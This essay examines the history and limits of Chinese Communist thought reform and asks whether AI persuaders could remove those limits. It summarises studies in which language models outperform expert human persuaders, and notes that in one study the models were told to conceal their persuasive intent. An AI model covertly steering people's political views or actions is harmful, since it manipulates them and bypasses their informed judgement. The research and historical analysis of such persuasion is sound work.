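# What limited historical thought reform, and whether AI removes the limits

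## What thought reform was and what it needed

Thought reform (*sixiang gaizao*) was the Chinese Communist Party's programme for replacing people's political and moral outlook with its own. The Party developed the method on captured soldiers from the late 1920s, applied it to its own members in the early 1940s, and extended it to prisons, universities, offices and villages after winning the civil war in 1949. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) distinguished two elements. In confession, people exposed and renounced the evil in their past and present. In re-education, they learned to see the world, and themselves, as the Party did.

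Party theorists argued that everybody needed thought reform because anyone who had grown up in the old society carried its "ideological poisons". Intellectuals were especially suspect, in their view, because only the propertied classes could afford an education. In a 1942 speech, Mao Zedong compared the reformer to a surgeon who takes out an appendix to save the patient. In *Brainwashing*, the social psychologist Edgar Schein contrasted the Chinese approach with Soviet practice. He wrote that Soviet police cut a prisoner off from all company and extracted a confession to justify a public trial before eliminating him, while the Chinese put a prisoner in a room with others further along in their reform and treated his confession as a step towards rehabilitation.

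### From captured soldiers to national campaigns

Chang Kuo-t'ao, an early Party leader who defected in 1938, told Lifton that the method began in small, isolated army units that held prisoners and needed recruits. The units treated ordinary enemy conscripts with unexpected leniency and invited them to air their grievances against landlords and officers, a practice the Communists called "vomiting bitter water." They then taught the conscripts to trace every grievance to the Nationalist government and let them choose between enlisting and going home. Captives who were won over told their own stories to new arrivals. Captured officers got longer, individual treatment from the most articulate men available.

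The Party's weakness explains much of this. It had no large urban working class behind it, and its guerrillas would starve if they could not win over the villagers they depended on for food. In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) add that Mao's reliance on peasants committed him to the unorthodox belief that people of any class origin could learn the correct political attitudes. Most of the Party's leaders had the wrong class origins themselves and had learned those attitudes.

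The version for educated people developed around Yan'an, the Party's base in the north-west, where the Party set up schools for intellectuals who had come to join the revolution. The schools copied a Moscow model but lacked qualified teachers and textbooks, and Chang thought this was one reason the students' own lives became so much of the subject matter. Between 1942 and 1944 the Party put its whole membership through a similar rectification campaign. Members had to examine their own thinking in front of a group, criticise one another, and work out how the doctrine applied to them, or face expulsion.

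So the Party had a tested routine when it took over the country. In the first great wave, from 1948 to 1952, it opened "revolutionary universities", sealed-off institutions where former officials, professors and students usually spent about six months in group study under cadres, the Party's trained workers. It also ran a penal version in the prisons and a series of campaigns. In one, late in 1951, the education ministry called together three thousand professors and administrators from Beijing and Tianjin, and the premier, Zhou Enlai, addressed them for five hours. Study groups then carried the campaign to universities across China. Professors published denunciations of their own careers, and some confessed before their students. A second wave followed in 1954 and 1955, directed at the liberal ideas of the scholar Hu Shih, at a reading of a classic novel that the Party considered wrong, and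 at the independent left-wing writer Hu Feng. *The Thought Remolding Campaign of the Chinese Communist Party-state* follows the effort over decades and through confessions from millions of citizens.

Westerners were peripheral to the programme. Several thousand United Nations soldiers went through a milder form of it in Korean War prison camps. The historian Rebecca Lemov, in an interview in Publishers Weekly's *Your Mind Is Not Your Own* (2025), says that the Marxist lectures there bored the prisoners, and that compulsory journals about their families, class and troubles worked better. Several hundred civilians, mostly missionaries, business people and professionals, went through the stronger form in prisons in mainland China.

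### One prisoner, from arrest to release

One of those civilians was a French physician whom Lifton calls Dr. Charles Vincent. He had practised in China for twenty years when five men with revolvers stopped him on a Shanghai street. They took him to a detention house and put him in a bare cell, eight feet by twelve, with eight Chinese prisoners. The authorities had picked these prisoners because they were advanced in their own reform, and reforming him could earn them merit towards release. They sat him in the middle of the floor, formed a circle and shouted that he was a spy. This treatment, called a "struggle", went on for hours before he saw an official.

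The first interrogation lasted ten hours, until six in the morning. It took three people: a "judge", an interpreter and a secretary. When Vincent maintained his innocence, the judge had his hands cuffed behind his back and then his ankles chained before sending him back to the cell. There he had to eat from a bowl with his mouth and needed his cellmates to open his trousers. By the second night he was willing to make up a confession, and said he belonged to an American spy ring. The judge rejected the story because its details were inconsistent. On the third night Vincent began to recount every conversation with friends and associates that he could remember from two decades.

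Vincent was not allowed to sleep for eight days and nights. Interrogators questioned him for most of each night. By day he dictated the previous night's confession to a fellow prisoner or stood through more struggle sessions. His cellmates wrote down his words, movements and expressions, and the cell chief reported daily to the prison officials and came back with instructions. By the end, Vincent would agree to any number the judge proposed. It had taken little more than a week to get his compliance, which means doing or saying what someone demands regardless of what one believes.

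Getting him to see himself as guilty took far longer. After three weeks the judge had him list everyone he knew in China, and within another two weeks the lists had turned into denunciations. About two months in, he started to learn the "people's standpoint", from which his ordinary life looked criminal. He had once told an American journalist that he had seen horse-drawn Communist artillery, which now counted as military intelligence, and a remark about the price of shoes counted as economic intelligence.

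Then the treatment abruptly improved. Officials took off the chains, let him sleep eight hours and spoke to him kindly. He balked three times, and each time they put the chains back on for two or three days. After about three weeks of this leniency he joined the cell's study sessions, which filled ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a newspaper or pamphlet, and each man in turn gave his opinion and criticised the others'. The discussion always turned to the prisoners themselves. Dropping a plate counted as wasting the people's money, and taking up too much room in bed was "imperialistic expansion". A man who confessed to no wrong thoughts for a week was considered to be resisting.

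After more than a year the judge reopened the case and reduced Vincent's long confession to eight crimes, each with some connection to real events. Fourteen more months of full-time study followed. By now Vincent was good at it and helping to reform others. In the third year he produced a shorter, more convincing confession, and the prison moved him to a better wing, gave him an hour outdoors each day and let him teach French and medicine. Finally he signed the confession on film and read it aloud for a sound recording. The judge sentenced him to three years, which he had already served, and the authorities expelled him from China.

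Reforming one foreign doctor took a great deal of effort. Just the last long stretch of study, at ten to sixteen hours a day, took roughly 4,000 to 7,000 hours. This required fewer resources than the hours suggest, because the cellmates were unpaid and were undergoing reform at the same time. But the arrangement also needed judges, interpreters, guards and cell chiefs, and control over when a prisoner slept, ate, spoke and relieved himself.

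Thought reform gave Vincent what he called "a special kind of belief", which he accepted in prison largely because disagreement brought trouble. Lifton met him five days after he crossed the border and talked with him for about eighteen hours. One evening Vincent dined with a Hong Kong merchant whom he took for a Communist sympathiser, and admitted his crimes to him in order. The next morning he wrote to his wife denying them all. "When I feel safe I am on one side," he explained. By the last interviews he was calling his captors cruel, though he still valued what re-education had taught him about opening himself to others. He never answered Lifton's later letters, so nobody knows which side he ended up on.

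### The two main studies

Most of what outsiders know about the effects of thought reform in these years comes from two small sets of interviews. Lifton, who had helped examine American prisoners returning from Korea, stopped in Hong Kong on his way home in January 1954 and stayed seventeen months. He interviewed twenty-five Westerners, of whom thirteen were missionaries and all but two were men. He typically saw them within days of their release and interviewed each for fifteen to twenty hours. He also interviewed fifteen Chinese, eleven of them through an interpreter, some for more than a year. He visited several of the Westerners again in the summer of 1958, and got information on twenty-one of the twenty-five through visits and letters.

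Schein and colleagues worked from 1957 to 1959 and interviewed fifteen Americans who had been through thought reform, about three to five years after their return. They looked for people who had faced the full force of reform in prison and had either changed or held out, and they say the sample is not representative. They published very little case material because there were so few such prisoners that disguising their details would not have protected their identities. Readers therefore have to take much of the analysis on trust, and Schein and colleagues ask them to treat the conclusions as hypotheses.

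Both studies found far more compliance than lasting conversion, meaning a change of outlook that a person holds sincerely and keeps after the pressure has ended. Neither can establish a rate of conversion for China. Lifton's Chinese subjects were refugees in Hong Kong, and he calls them all essentially failures of thought reform. People it had converted had little reason to flee there. The Westerners are better documented, but they were not the programme's intended targets. Schein thought it quite unlikely that the Party had arrested any of them in order to reform them, and guessed that perhaps no more than fifty had received the full treatment. Weak results with foreign priests and doctors, whom the state was about to expel, may be a poor guide to the programme's effect on a nineteen-year-old in Beijing with a career ahead of him.

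### Why scholars distrust the word "brainwashing"

The popular name for thought reform, "brainwashing", came from Edward Hunter, an American journalist who published *Brainwashing in Red China* in 1951. He took the word from a Chinese colloquialism, *xi nao*, "wash brain". Within a few years Americans were applying it to advertising, psychotherapy and the Supreme Court. Lifton objected to this loose usage, and even more to the idea that brainwashing was an irresistible and magical method for gaining total control over a mind.

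Schein and colleagues gave up the term for a related reason. People who used it in a semi-technical way imagined scientists breaking a prisoner down and replacing his old beliefs with new ones. The former prisoners were neither broken nor psychotic. Other people had argued with them intensely for years in a place they could not leave, which the book calls coercive persuasion. Many writers had traced the methods to the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes, but Schein and colleagues found no evidence of a connection. The CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein*, an unsigned piece that also covers Lifton's book, calls "brainwashing" a misnomer and concludes that the methods grew by trial and error out of military and political needs.

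Scholars have also questioned the politics of the word "brainwashing." The law professor Ryan Mitchell explains in Feet in 2 Worlds' *How to Wash Your Brain* (2024) that the Chinese expression dates from the 1890s, when reformers in the last years of the empire were urging their countrymen to adopt modern ideas. Mitchell's essay *China and the Political Myth of 'Brainwashing'* treats the modern word as an accusation that opponents cannot think for themselves. Lemov still uses the term, and the historian Aminda Smith, in *Were Cold Warriors Right about Brainwashing*, notes that her colleagues tend to dismiss the old claims as Cold War hyperbole and re-examines those claims using Chinese-language sources. Still, the word is a poor starting point for explaining why thought reform fell short, because it implies a method with no limits.

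### Bottleneck or ceiling

Either a bottleneck or a psychological ceiling could have limited conversion. A bottleneck is a scarce input, such as skilled persuaders or time, whose increase would raise the rate of lasting conversion. A psychological ceiling is a limit that remains however much labour, control and time the organisers supply. The way to tell them apart is to ask, for each input, whether more of it would have produced more lasting conversion.

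The test is easy to misapply. Vincent's chains would look very effective if one counted confessions, since they got results in two days, but they produced only compliance. Scarcity alone doesn't show that an input was a limit either. The Yan'an schools were short of textbooks, and if Chang was right, the shortage pushed them towards the personal, introspective method that became central to the programme. Several inputs may also have had to increase together. Extra persuaders may achieve nothing with people who go home every evening to families who disagree, and someone who varied only the number of persuaders would then mistake this second bottleneck for a ceiling.

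Vincent's own case fits either reading. Eight men worked on him in a locked room for more than three years, yet within days of leaving he was changing sides according to the company he was in. That suggests a limit to how far such pressure could change him. But the pressure also stopped when he left China. Vincent said he had expected the capitalist world to treat him as a criminal, and had planned to go to the Communist Party in his own country, which might look after him. Instead, his consulate sent a man out to meet his ship, found him a pleasant room and gave him money. If a Communist had met the ship and kept talking to him every day for the next ten years, he might have stayed converted.

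In the 1950s no government could have supplied that companion to more than a handful of people. A language model can now talk with anyone at any hour, in any language, for very little money. Would the Party have converted more people, or only obtained more confessions, if it could have given every prisoner, student and professor a persuader like this during reform and for years afterwards?

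## Compliance, changed opinion and lasting conversion

Thought reform could produce compliance, changed attitudes or lasting conversion. Vincent's confession was an example of compliance. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as land reform or the American government. Lasting conversion was the Party's larger aim, and it normally involves a change in values, the general standards, such as loyalty or freedom, that guide many attitudes at once. People can comply without changing their attitudes, as when they sign statements they think are false. Their attitudes can also change without conversion, as when they come to admire a government's hospitals but don't want to serve it.

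The success rate of thought reform among the twenty-five Westerners whom Lifton interviewed depends on whether one counts confessions or conversions. Wolters (1971), in *The Code of Conduct*, a thesis on how captured American servicemen should behave, notes that all twenty-five made incriminating confessions, after anything from two days to several weeks. Lifton judged that only one of them had truly converted.

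Father Francis Luca, an Italian priest, was one of the twenty-five. He had expected his arrest and had resolved to defend the Church and say nothing false. After two weeks he falsely confessed to three major crimes. Years after his release he was critical of much that his Church had done in China, but he rejected the Communists' exaggerated version of it. He had liberal leanings before his arrest, so it's unclear whether prison changed his mind about the Church, but it didn't make him a Communist.

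### Schein's types of influence

Schein and colleagues found it far too crude to sort the returned American prisoners into those who had resisted, those who had confessed, and those who had confessed and changed their attitudes. Two prisoners could sign identical confessions, one out of opportunism and the other because he had come to see himself as guilty. The researchers decided to sort people by what the experience meant for their later lives and to ignore how useful it had been to the Communists.

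A very few prisoners showed no influence at all. They signed nothing and came home calm and, if anything, more determined to fight Communism. Others also kept their opinions, but learning to shut out what their captors told them in prison had dulled some of their ordinary feelings. They were tense and restless after their release, and one man was almost unmoved when he heard that his brother had died.

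Other people complied without changing their minds. Some gave as little as they could. They signed confessions that stretched the truth but weren't technically false, took care not to compromise anyone important to them, and felt no guilt afterwards. Many were older missionaries, who had expected nothing better from Communists and saw their cellmates as people in need of pity and guidance. Others confessed to things they knew were false to make the pressure stop, often assuming they could easily take it all back at home. They were ashamed of having given in and furious with the people who had made them do it, and some went on lecture tours or wrote books to expose Communism. The methods that produced their confessions probably made them less likely to convert.

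The returnees who best fitted the popular idea of brainwashing belonged to a small group whose new attitudes, in Schein's account, were grafted onto the old ones. On their release they told reporters about their own espionage and praised their captors' leniency. They repeated the same points compulsively, in stock phrases about imperialists and warmongers. Between a few weeks and a year later, they began to review what had happened. They noticed that their new views clashed with their other beliefs and with facts they could now check, and they turned against the people who had taught them. Anyone who had tested them on the day they left China would have counted them as converts.

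A few others went on judging things by standards they had learned in prison. They used less jargon and seemed more at ease. They felt guilty about small luxuries such as buying some prints, worried about talking down to people, and dropped old friends who now seemed frivolous or selfish. Some settled into this outlook, while others kept swinging between gratitude for their imprisonment and horror at it. They criticised American politics and economics openly. But as far as the researchers could tell, none had joined a political group or shifted their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists. The Party wanted obedience and commitment, so in that sense it had failed even with them.

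One prisoner's account suggests how reform could shift a person's values without replacing them. After holding out for two years, he had a personal crisis in which he remembered stepping out of a friend's gate one November morning and finding a man who had starved to death on the doorstep. He realised that he had mostly felt annoyed that his day had started badly. He came to see his whole life as selfish, and he was still struggling with this after his release. But his own family had suffered in the Depression, so he would already have believed that a starving man matters, and reform gave that belief much more weight.

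### Lifton's Westerners, four years on

Only one of the twenty-five released Westerners Lifton studied was a convert, a Jesuit he called Father Simon. Lifton also heard about scores of others, and thought one or possibly two of them might count as converts. Three or four years after their release, most of his subjects expressed a harsher view of Communism than they had held before their arrest.

Lifton still believed that prison thought reform had a deep and lasting effect. He wrote that a person who has been through it never completely casts off "its picture of the world and of himself." Luca and another priest, Father Vechten, went on compulsively weighing what their captors had taught them. The former prisoners were left with guilt and a lasting fear of total control, and Lifton believed some of them had a buried wish to go through it again to atone. Yet they consistently told him that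 the experience had done them good. They felt more sensitive to other people's feelings, and more confident and flexible in dealing with them. His best explanation was that they had reached the limit of what they could bear and had come through it.

The buried wish is a psychoanalyst's inference that nobody could check. Lifton also had no comparison group of people who had spent three years in a Chinese prison without any attempt to reform them, and brutal imprisonment might well produce lasting fear and guilt by itself. But it is harder to explain the specific ideas that stayed with these people by imprisonment alone. Years later, the missionaries were still trying to work out whether they really had been agents of imperialism, a charge from their reform that they had neither accepted nor been able to dismiss.

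### Chinese intellectuals and soldiers

Lifton judged the early campaigns much more successful with Chinese people than with Westerners. He based this on what his Chinese informants and others who had been in the country told him about how people around them reacted. Their estimates agreed closely.

Lifton divided the intellectuals into three groups. Zealous converts felt reborn along with their country. They were mostly young and were a minority of intellectuals overall, though Lifton thought they might have been a majority of those aged fifteen to twenty-two. Resisters, also a minority, found the programme suffocating. They were often less friendly to Communism after their reform than before it, and those who stayed in China had to hide their views. Most intellectuals were adapters, who believed part of the message but were mainly trying to get through a stressful experience and find a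 place in the new society. Lifton saw this as an old pattern, since Chinese scholars had long accepted changes of dynasty and worked for the new rulers without much enthusiasm or outright opposition.

He attributed the difference to the immense appeal of nationalism, the place reform offered people in a group within their own society, and the repetition of the lesson in daily life outside the study sessions.

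These estimates may be too high, because adapters often tried to quiet their own doubts by behaving like zealous converts. A classmate could easily have mistaken them for real converts, and so could the Party. In 1956 Zhou Enlai cited a survey of 141 teachers at four colleges, in which the share of "progressive" teachers had risen from 18 to 41 per cent in six years, while the share of "backward" ones had fallen from 28 to 15 per cent. But the teachers had good reason to want the Party to grade them well. Two years later, after intellectuals had been invited to criticise the Party and had done so bitterly, official commentators put "only a few" of them in the top category.

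*Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, 1959) drew on some forty interviews that an American research team held with Chinese soldiers captured in Korea. The Chinese army had required these men to explain even small daily acts in terms of Party doctrine. Nearly all had conformed almost at once, and how well a man adapted was unrelated to his loyalty. Some still supported the Communists when interviewed, but only one was a dedicated Communist who had thought through what the doctrine meant for his own life.

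Disaffected soldiers worked especially hard to avoid suspicion. One man swore loyalty to the Party but silently refused to assent to the part of the oath that renounced his family. He lost control only when he learned that his parents had been executed, and then he denounced the Communists in public. A former Nationalist officer sustained himself by repeating an old story about a captive prince who has to eat his conqueror's excrement for ten years, then later returns with an army and wins. Meanwhile, he wrote to his old squad urging them to accept the Communist programme. He didn't believe a word of the letter, but it was still effective, because he was convinced that his men would never follow him again.

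Few of these soldiers felt guilty about saying things they didn't believe. "I had to," they explained. The Americans who signed false confessions, by contrast, felt ashamed. This difference suggests that people in China could often comply without their deeper loyalties being affected. However, the sample leaves out both extremes. The Communists had probably deported or executed the most stubborn resisters, and Kirkpatrick and Uliassi reasoned that a complete believer would have died rather than be captured.

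### American prisoners in Korea

The Chinese usually began by asking their American prisoners for something small. According to the blog Global Dashboard, they would get a man to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, and then to share it in a discussion group or a radio broadcast. The blog quotes Schein as writing that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether, and that most prisoners did things that seemed trivial to them but the Chinese could use.

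Estimates of how many prisoners collaborated depend on the definition used. Wolters reports that more than 70 per cent of the captured Americans cooperated to some degree, and that nearly a third acted as informers or propagandists. A team under Julius Segal, which studied all 3,323 returning Army prisoners, used a stricter test and classed 15 per cent as "participators", meaning men who had been recommended for court-martial or dishonourable discharge. It classed 5 per cent as resisters and placed the other 80 per cent in between. According to Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, a review of *March to Calumny* by the sociologist Albert Biderman, Biderman thought that even the official estimates were grossly exaggerated, and blamed military officials who wanted to show that the Army needed more discipline.

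Of the 7,190 Americans the Communists captured, 2,730 died and 21 refused to go home, about half of one per cent of the survivors. The number who refused is an uncertain count of converts. Some may have stayed because they had informed on fellow prisoners and had good reason to fear an American court, while others who had come to believe in Communism may have gone home to see their families.

Segal's team then compared 238 participators with 138 resisters and a sample of the men in between. Participators and resisters hardly differed in age, education, religion, rank or length of service. More than three quarters of the participators had met with little or no threat or physical abuse, and only 3 per cent had suffered severe mistreatment. The resisters were treated worst, usually because they resisted. The two groups did differ in their response to rewards such as better food, clothing and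 money. Promises of reward influenced 92 per cent of the participators and left 90 per cent of the resisters unmoved. These figures may be partly circular, since a man's collaboration is itself evidence that the rewards worked on him. But they fit the other evidence that the Chinese got cooperation mostly by offering rewards.

Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners, found a wider range of motives. Some collaborated for personal gain and others out of fear. Some persuaded themselves that they were infiltrating the Chinese and gathering intelligence. Others sincerely thought they were doing the right thing. These men tended to be younger, with low status at home, and they liked the standing and privileges that came with being a "progressive". Schein thought the indoctrination had not been very effective, but the control over the prisoners' social life had been.

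### Did it fail?

The attempt to convert Western prisoners can fairly be called a failure, but that judgement is much less secure for the whole programme, partly because the numbers are tiny. Even if Lifton's twenty-five subjects had been a random sample, one convert among them would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true conversion rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 20 per cent, and a method that converted one foreign priest or businessman in five would be quite remarkable.

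Lifton's reliance on refugees makes reform look weaker than it was. Schein and colleagues, however, deliberately included Americans who were supposed to have been successfully brainwashed, and still found nobody who had changed sides. Their study is the best evidence for the verdict, although it covers only fifteen people.

The return home is a more serious problem. As in Vincent's case, once the Westerners were released, families, newspapers and employers began pushing them the other way. Schein and colleagues expected the views of the undecided to depend on the company they found. For the Chinese who stayed, the pressure to reform never ended for long. Neither group, then, shows what a reformed person would have believed if everyone had left him alone. The evidence is consistent with reform having worked on many young Chinese while failing on almost every foreigner.

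### What the AI trials measure

Most experiments on persuasion by AI measure attitudes. People rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a chatbot that tries to change their minds, and rate their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the average difference between their ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did.

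Researchers ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the second experiment, they also raised support for the petitions by 0.15 of a standard deviation, a modest shift compared with how much people's views varied.

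Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type in the first. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies.

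The researchers tested so few strategies, with such similar effects on signing, that they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But they also found that opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

Such a signature is therefore a poor comparison for Vincent's confession. Nobody threatened the participants, and many of the extra signers were acting on a view they already held. The Korean camps are a closer parallel. One of the strategies moved people from shared values to a stated intention to an explicit pledge, so that signing seemed consistent, and it raised signing by 20.6 points. The Chinese had used a similar progression to move prisoners from a casual admission about America to a radio broadcast, although they were asking for much more, from men who couldn't leave. Hackenburg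 and colleagues point out that their participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and that signing a petition is a small commitment.

Neither measure can detect lasting conversion, because the researchers recorded both opinions and signatures in the same session as the conversation. At that stage, Schein's grafted converts would still have been praising their captors. To tell a grafted opinion from a lasting one, researchers have to ask again months later, after the person has spent time among people who disagree.

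## The supply of skilled persuaders

Schein and colleagues found little in thought reform that was new in theory, but they were struck by how much effort the Party was willing to put into changing one person's politics. Most of this effort was talk, and somebody had to lead it. If few people could lead it well, that shortage limited thought reform, and a machine that argues as well as an expert should remove the limit.

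### What cadres did

A cadre's job was to study the students as well as argue with them. A young man whom Lifton calls Mr. Hu led one of ten study groups in his class at a revolutionary university. A theorist from Beijing opened the first course by lecturing to a thousand students for more than five hours, and the groups then discussed the lecture all day, every day, until the next one. Once or twice a day, Hu and the other leaders met a cadre to discuss their members one by one. Hu had expected to teach Communism, but within weeks the cadre was asking less about Marxism, and Hu found the Communists "more interested in my helping them to study the students."

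The students supplied most of the material. They wrote a "thought summary" at the end of every course. At the end of their training they had ten days to write a life history of 5,000 to 25,000 characters, beginning two generations back. Each student read his aloud, and every member of the group had to sign it, so they all shared the blame if he had left something out. Study groups outside the universities also used autobiographies, which began at the age of seven. People who couldn't write dictated theirs to scribes in street booths. Group leaders searched the autobiographies for the origins of each person's "backward" ideas.

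Cadres followed up in private on what they learned. Hu's self-criticisms were correct but perfunctory, so they took him aside, said he seemed troubled, and told him about other headstrong young men who had got over their individualism and risen high in the Party. When kindness failed, one cadre hinted that Hu might be publicly denounced. Hu had reason to take both the promise and the threat seriously, because students could not graduate until the school had approved their final summaries, and there were rumours of students going to prison for reform by labour.

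In the prisons, several people shared this work. Schein and colleagues list eight roles, from the arresting officer to the judge. Guards enforced the routine and stayed impersonal. The interrogator formed an intense relationship with the prisoner, swung between fatherly concern and contempt, and might then break off contact for as long as six months. The prisoner usually saw him as the man who could settle his case. Interpreters sometimes played the sympathetic friend who would help settle it.

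Cadres also had to set an example. Chang Kuo-t'ao told Lifton that the Communists knew how much their own dedication and discipline impressed their captives. In the guerrilla years, setting this example could be dangerous. According to an account that Schein and colleagues quote, the Communists in central Hebei lost a third of their county magistrates in one year. An official there could survive only if peasant families took great risks to protect him, so he had to win them over one at a time. The villagers could see what he was risking for his beliefs.

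### How the Party stretched its cadres

Trained cadres were already scarce during the war with Japan, when the Communists were expanding into new territory and losing people in the fighting, and Yan'an trained only a few hundred cadres a year. After 1949 they had a whole country to reform. Some prison interrogators had taken only a three-month indoctrination course, much like the one their prisoners went through. Staff who didn't understand the method, or whose superiors wanted a confession quickly, could fall back on force. Schein and colleagues judged the Beijing prisons the most effective. That fits the idea that a shortage of good cadres limited thought reform, although those prisons also had better facilities and were closer to the leaders pushing for reform.

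The Party coped by putting people to work on one another while they were still undergoing reform themselves. Vincent's crowded cell was typical, since most of the prisoners Schein and colleagues knew about had five to eight cellmates. The authorities chose one man as leader, and one or two others always seemed to want his job. The leader knew he could lose his position and his progress towards release if he didn't work hard enough on the newcomer. He and the others also seem to have meant much of what they said. They had already accepted their own guilt, which made it easier for them to believe in the newcomer's.

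These amateurs may have mattered more than the professionals. Schein and colleagues looked for predictors of which prisoners changed, and the only consistent one was an intense struggle with cellmates who were further along in their own reform. Prisoners had reason to distrust an interrogator because of his power over them, whereas a cellmate had sat in the middle of the same circle a few months earlier and was answering objections he had recently held himself.

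The army had also used its skilled persuaders sparingly. Converts talked to new captives, while the most articulate men were saved for long discussions with captured officers about their personal part in the civil war. The Yan'an schools used their students' lives as study material, so each new class brought new material.

After 1949 the Party spread this system across the country. Groups of ten or twelve people met where they worked or lived, for one to four hours a day. About a tenth of the people in a typical workplace were propagandists, and the Party said that in special campaigns it could mobilise 15 per cent of the population to work on the other 85 per cent. In one hotel, the seven porters on the third floor met on a stair landing at eleven every morning and confessed to faults such as answering a bell too slowly.

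Most thought reform was much less intensive than what Vincent went through. In one city, cadres gave 625 talks to 70,000 listeners in two weeks and held 270 group discussions with 25,000 participants. The discussions averaged more than ninety people, so most participants can hardly have spoken. Even so, there were so many campaigns that people couldn't get their work done, and in 1953 the Party had to launch another one to deal with the problem.

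Amateur persuaders were also unreliable. Hu hated informing on his group and told the cadres as little as he could. A member of the Communist Youth Corps took a considerable risk to warn him that the cadres were discussing his case. Schein and colleagues heard of prisoners who withstood isolation only because a guard had shown them some small sign of sympathy. An AI system would not withhold information, warn people or show them sympathy unless somebody had built it to.

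Hu's own case suggests that the Party lacked more than better persuaders. He arrived sympathetic to Communism and knew more theory than most of his classmates, and three cadres took a particular interest in him. He spent his free time in the library to escape them, and read Lenin there. He concluded that what he hated about the university was exactly what Lenin had taught, and he began to question Communism as a whole. He later fled to Hong Kong. Hu was only one man, and a refugee, but he got far more skilled attention than most people, and it seems to have helped turn him against Communism.

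### Officials in Xinjiang homes

The Party was still relying on human labour sixty years later. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that the authorities in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples, had mobilised more than a million officials in December 2017 to spend a week living in people's homes, mainly in the countryside. They then extended the scheme to stays of at least five days every two months. The visitors gave political lessons, asked about the family's life and opinions, and reported on its religious habits.

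A million officials who kept this up for a year would spend 30 million days in other people's homes, as many as 125,000 full-time employees work at 240 days a year. Much of that time went to surveillance, so the total overstates the Party's effort on persuasion alone. Outsiders don't know how many hosts changed their minds, and the hosts had good reason to pretend they had. A chatbot could have taken over the political lessons, but it couldn't have joined the family at home and observed who prayed.

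### AI against expert persuaders

Early language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a statistically insignificant difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour. But the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of the twelve comparisons tested a single written message, so the persuader could not answer objections. The results also varied much more between studies than chance would explain.

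Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models in live conversation against much stronger opponents. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations, either with an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 or with one of 295 human persuaders. The first three experiments measured how many points the conversation moved support for one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

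The human persuaders included 87 people selected through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 contestants. Another 56 were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

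The AI moved people about 13 points further than the control chat did, and it beat every group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

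The coaching took eight hours. Debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but they became only about one point more persuasive, which could easily have been chance. (The AI's lead over them comes from the second experiment alone, so it doesn't quite match the overall average.)

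There was no sign that this average hid a few brilliant individuals. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders, which count the coached debaters twice, was above the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

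The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6p compared with the control group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3p. The AI's advantage over the canvassers came mostly from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

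These results are impressive, but a pound is not much to ask for, and the changes in opinion and the generosity had both largely or entirely faded when the researchers checked months later. The participants had also volunteered for online studies, and their persuaders were strangers. Canvassers usually work face to face, so they may have been less effective when typing. The AI still outperformed the human experts in the setting that the researchers tested, but the results leave open how it would compare with someone in the same room whom the listener already knew.

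### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. To test whether length and speed explained why the AI was more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI models to the debaters' pace and told them to write replies of similar length. The AI's lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

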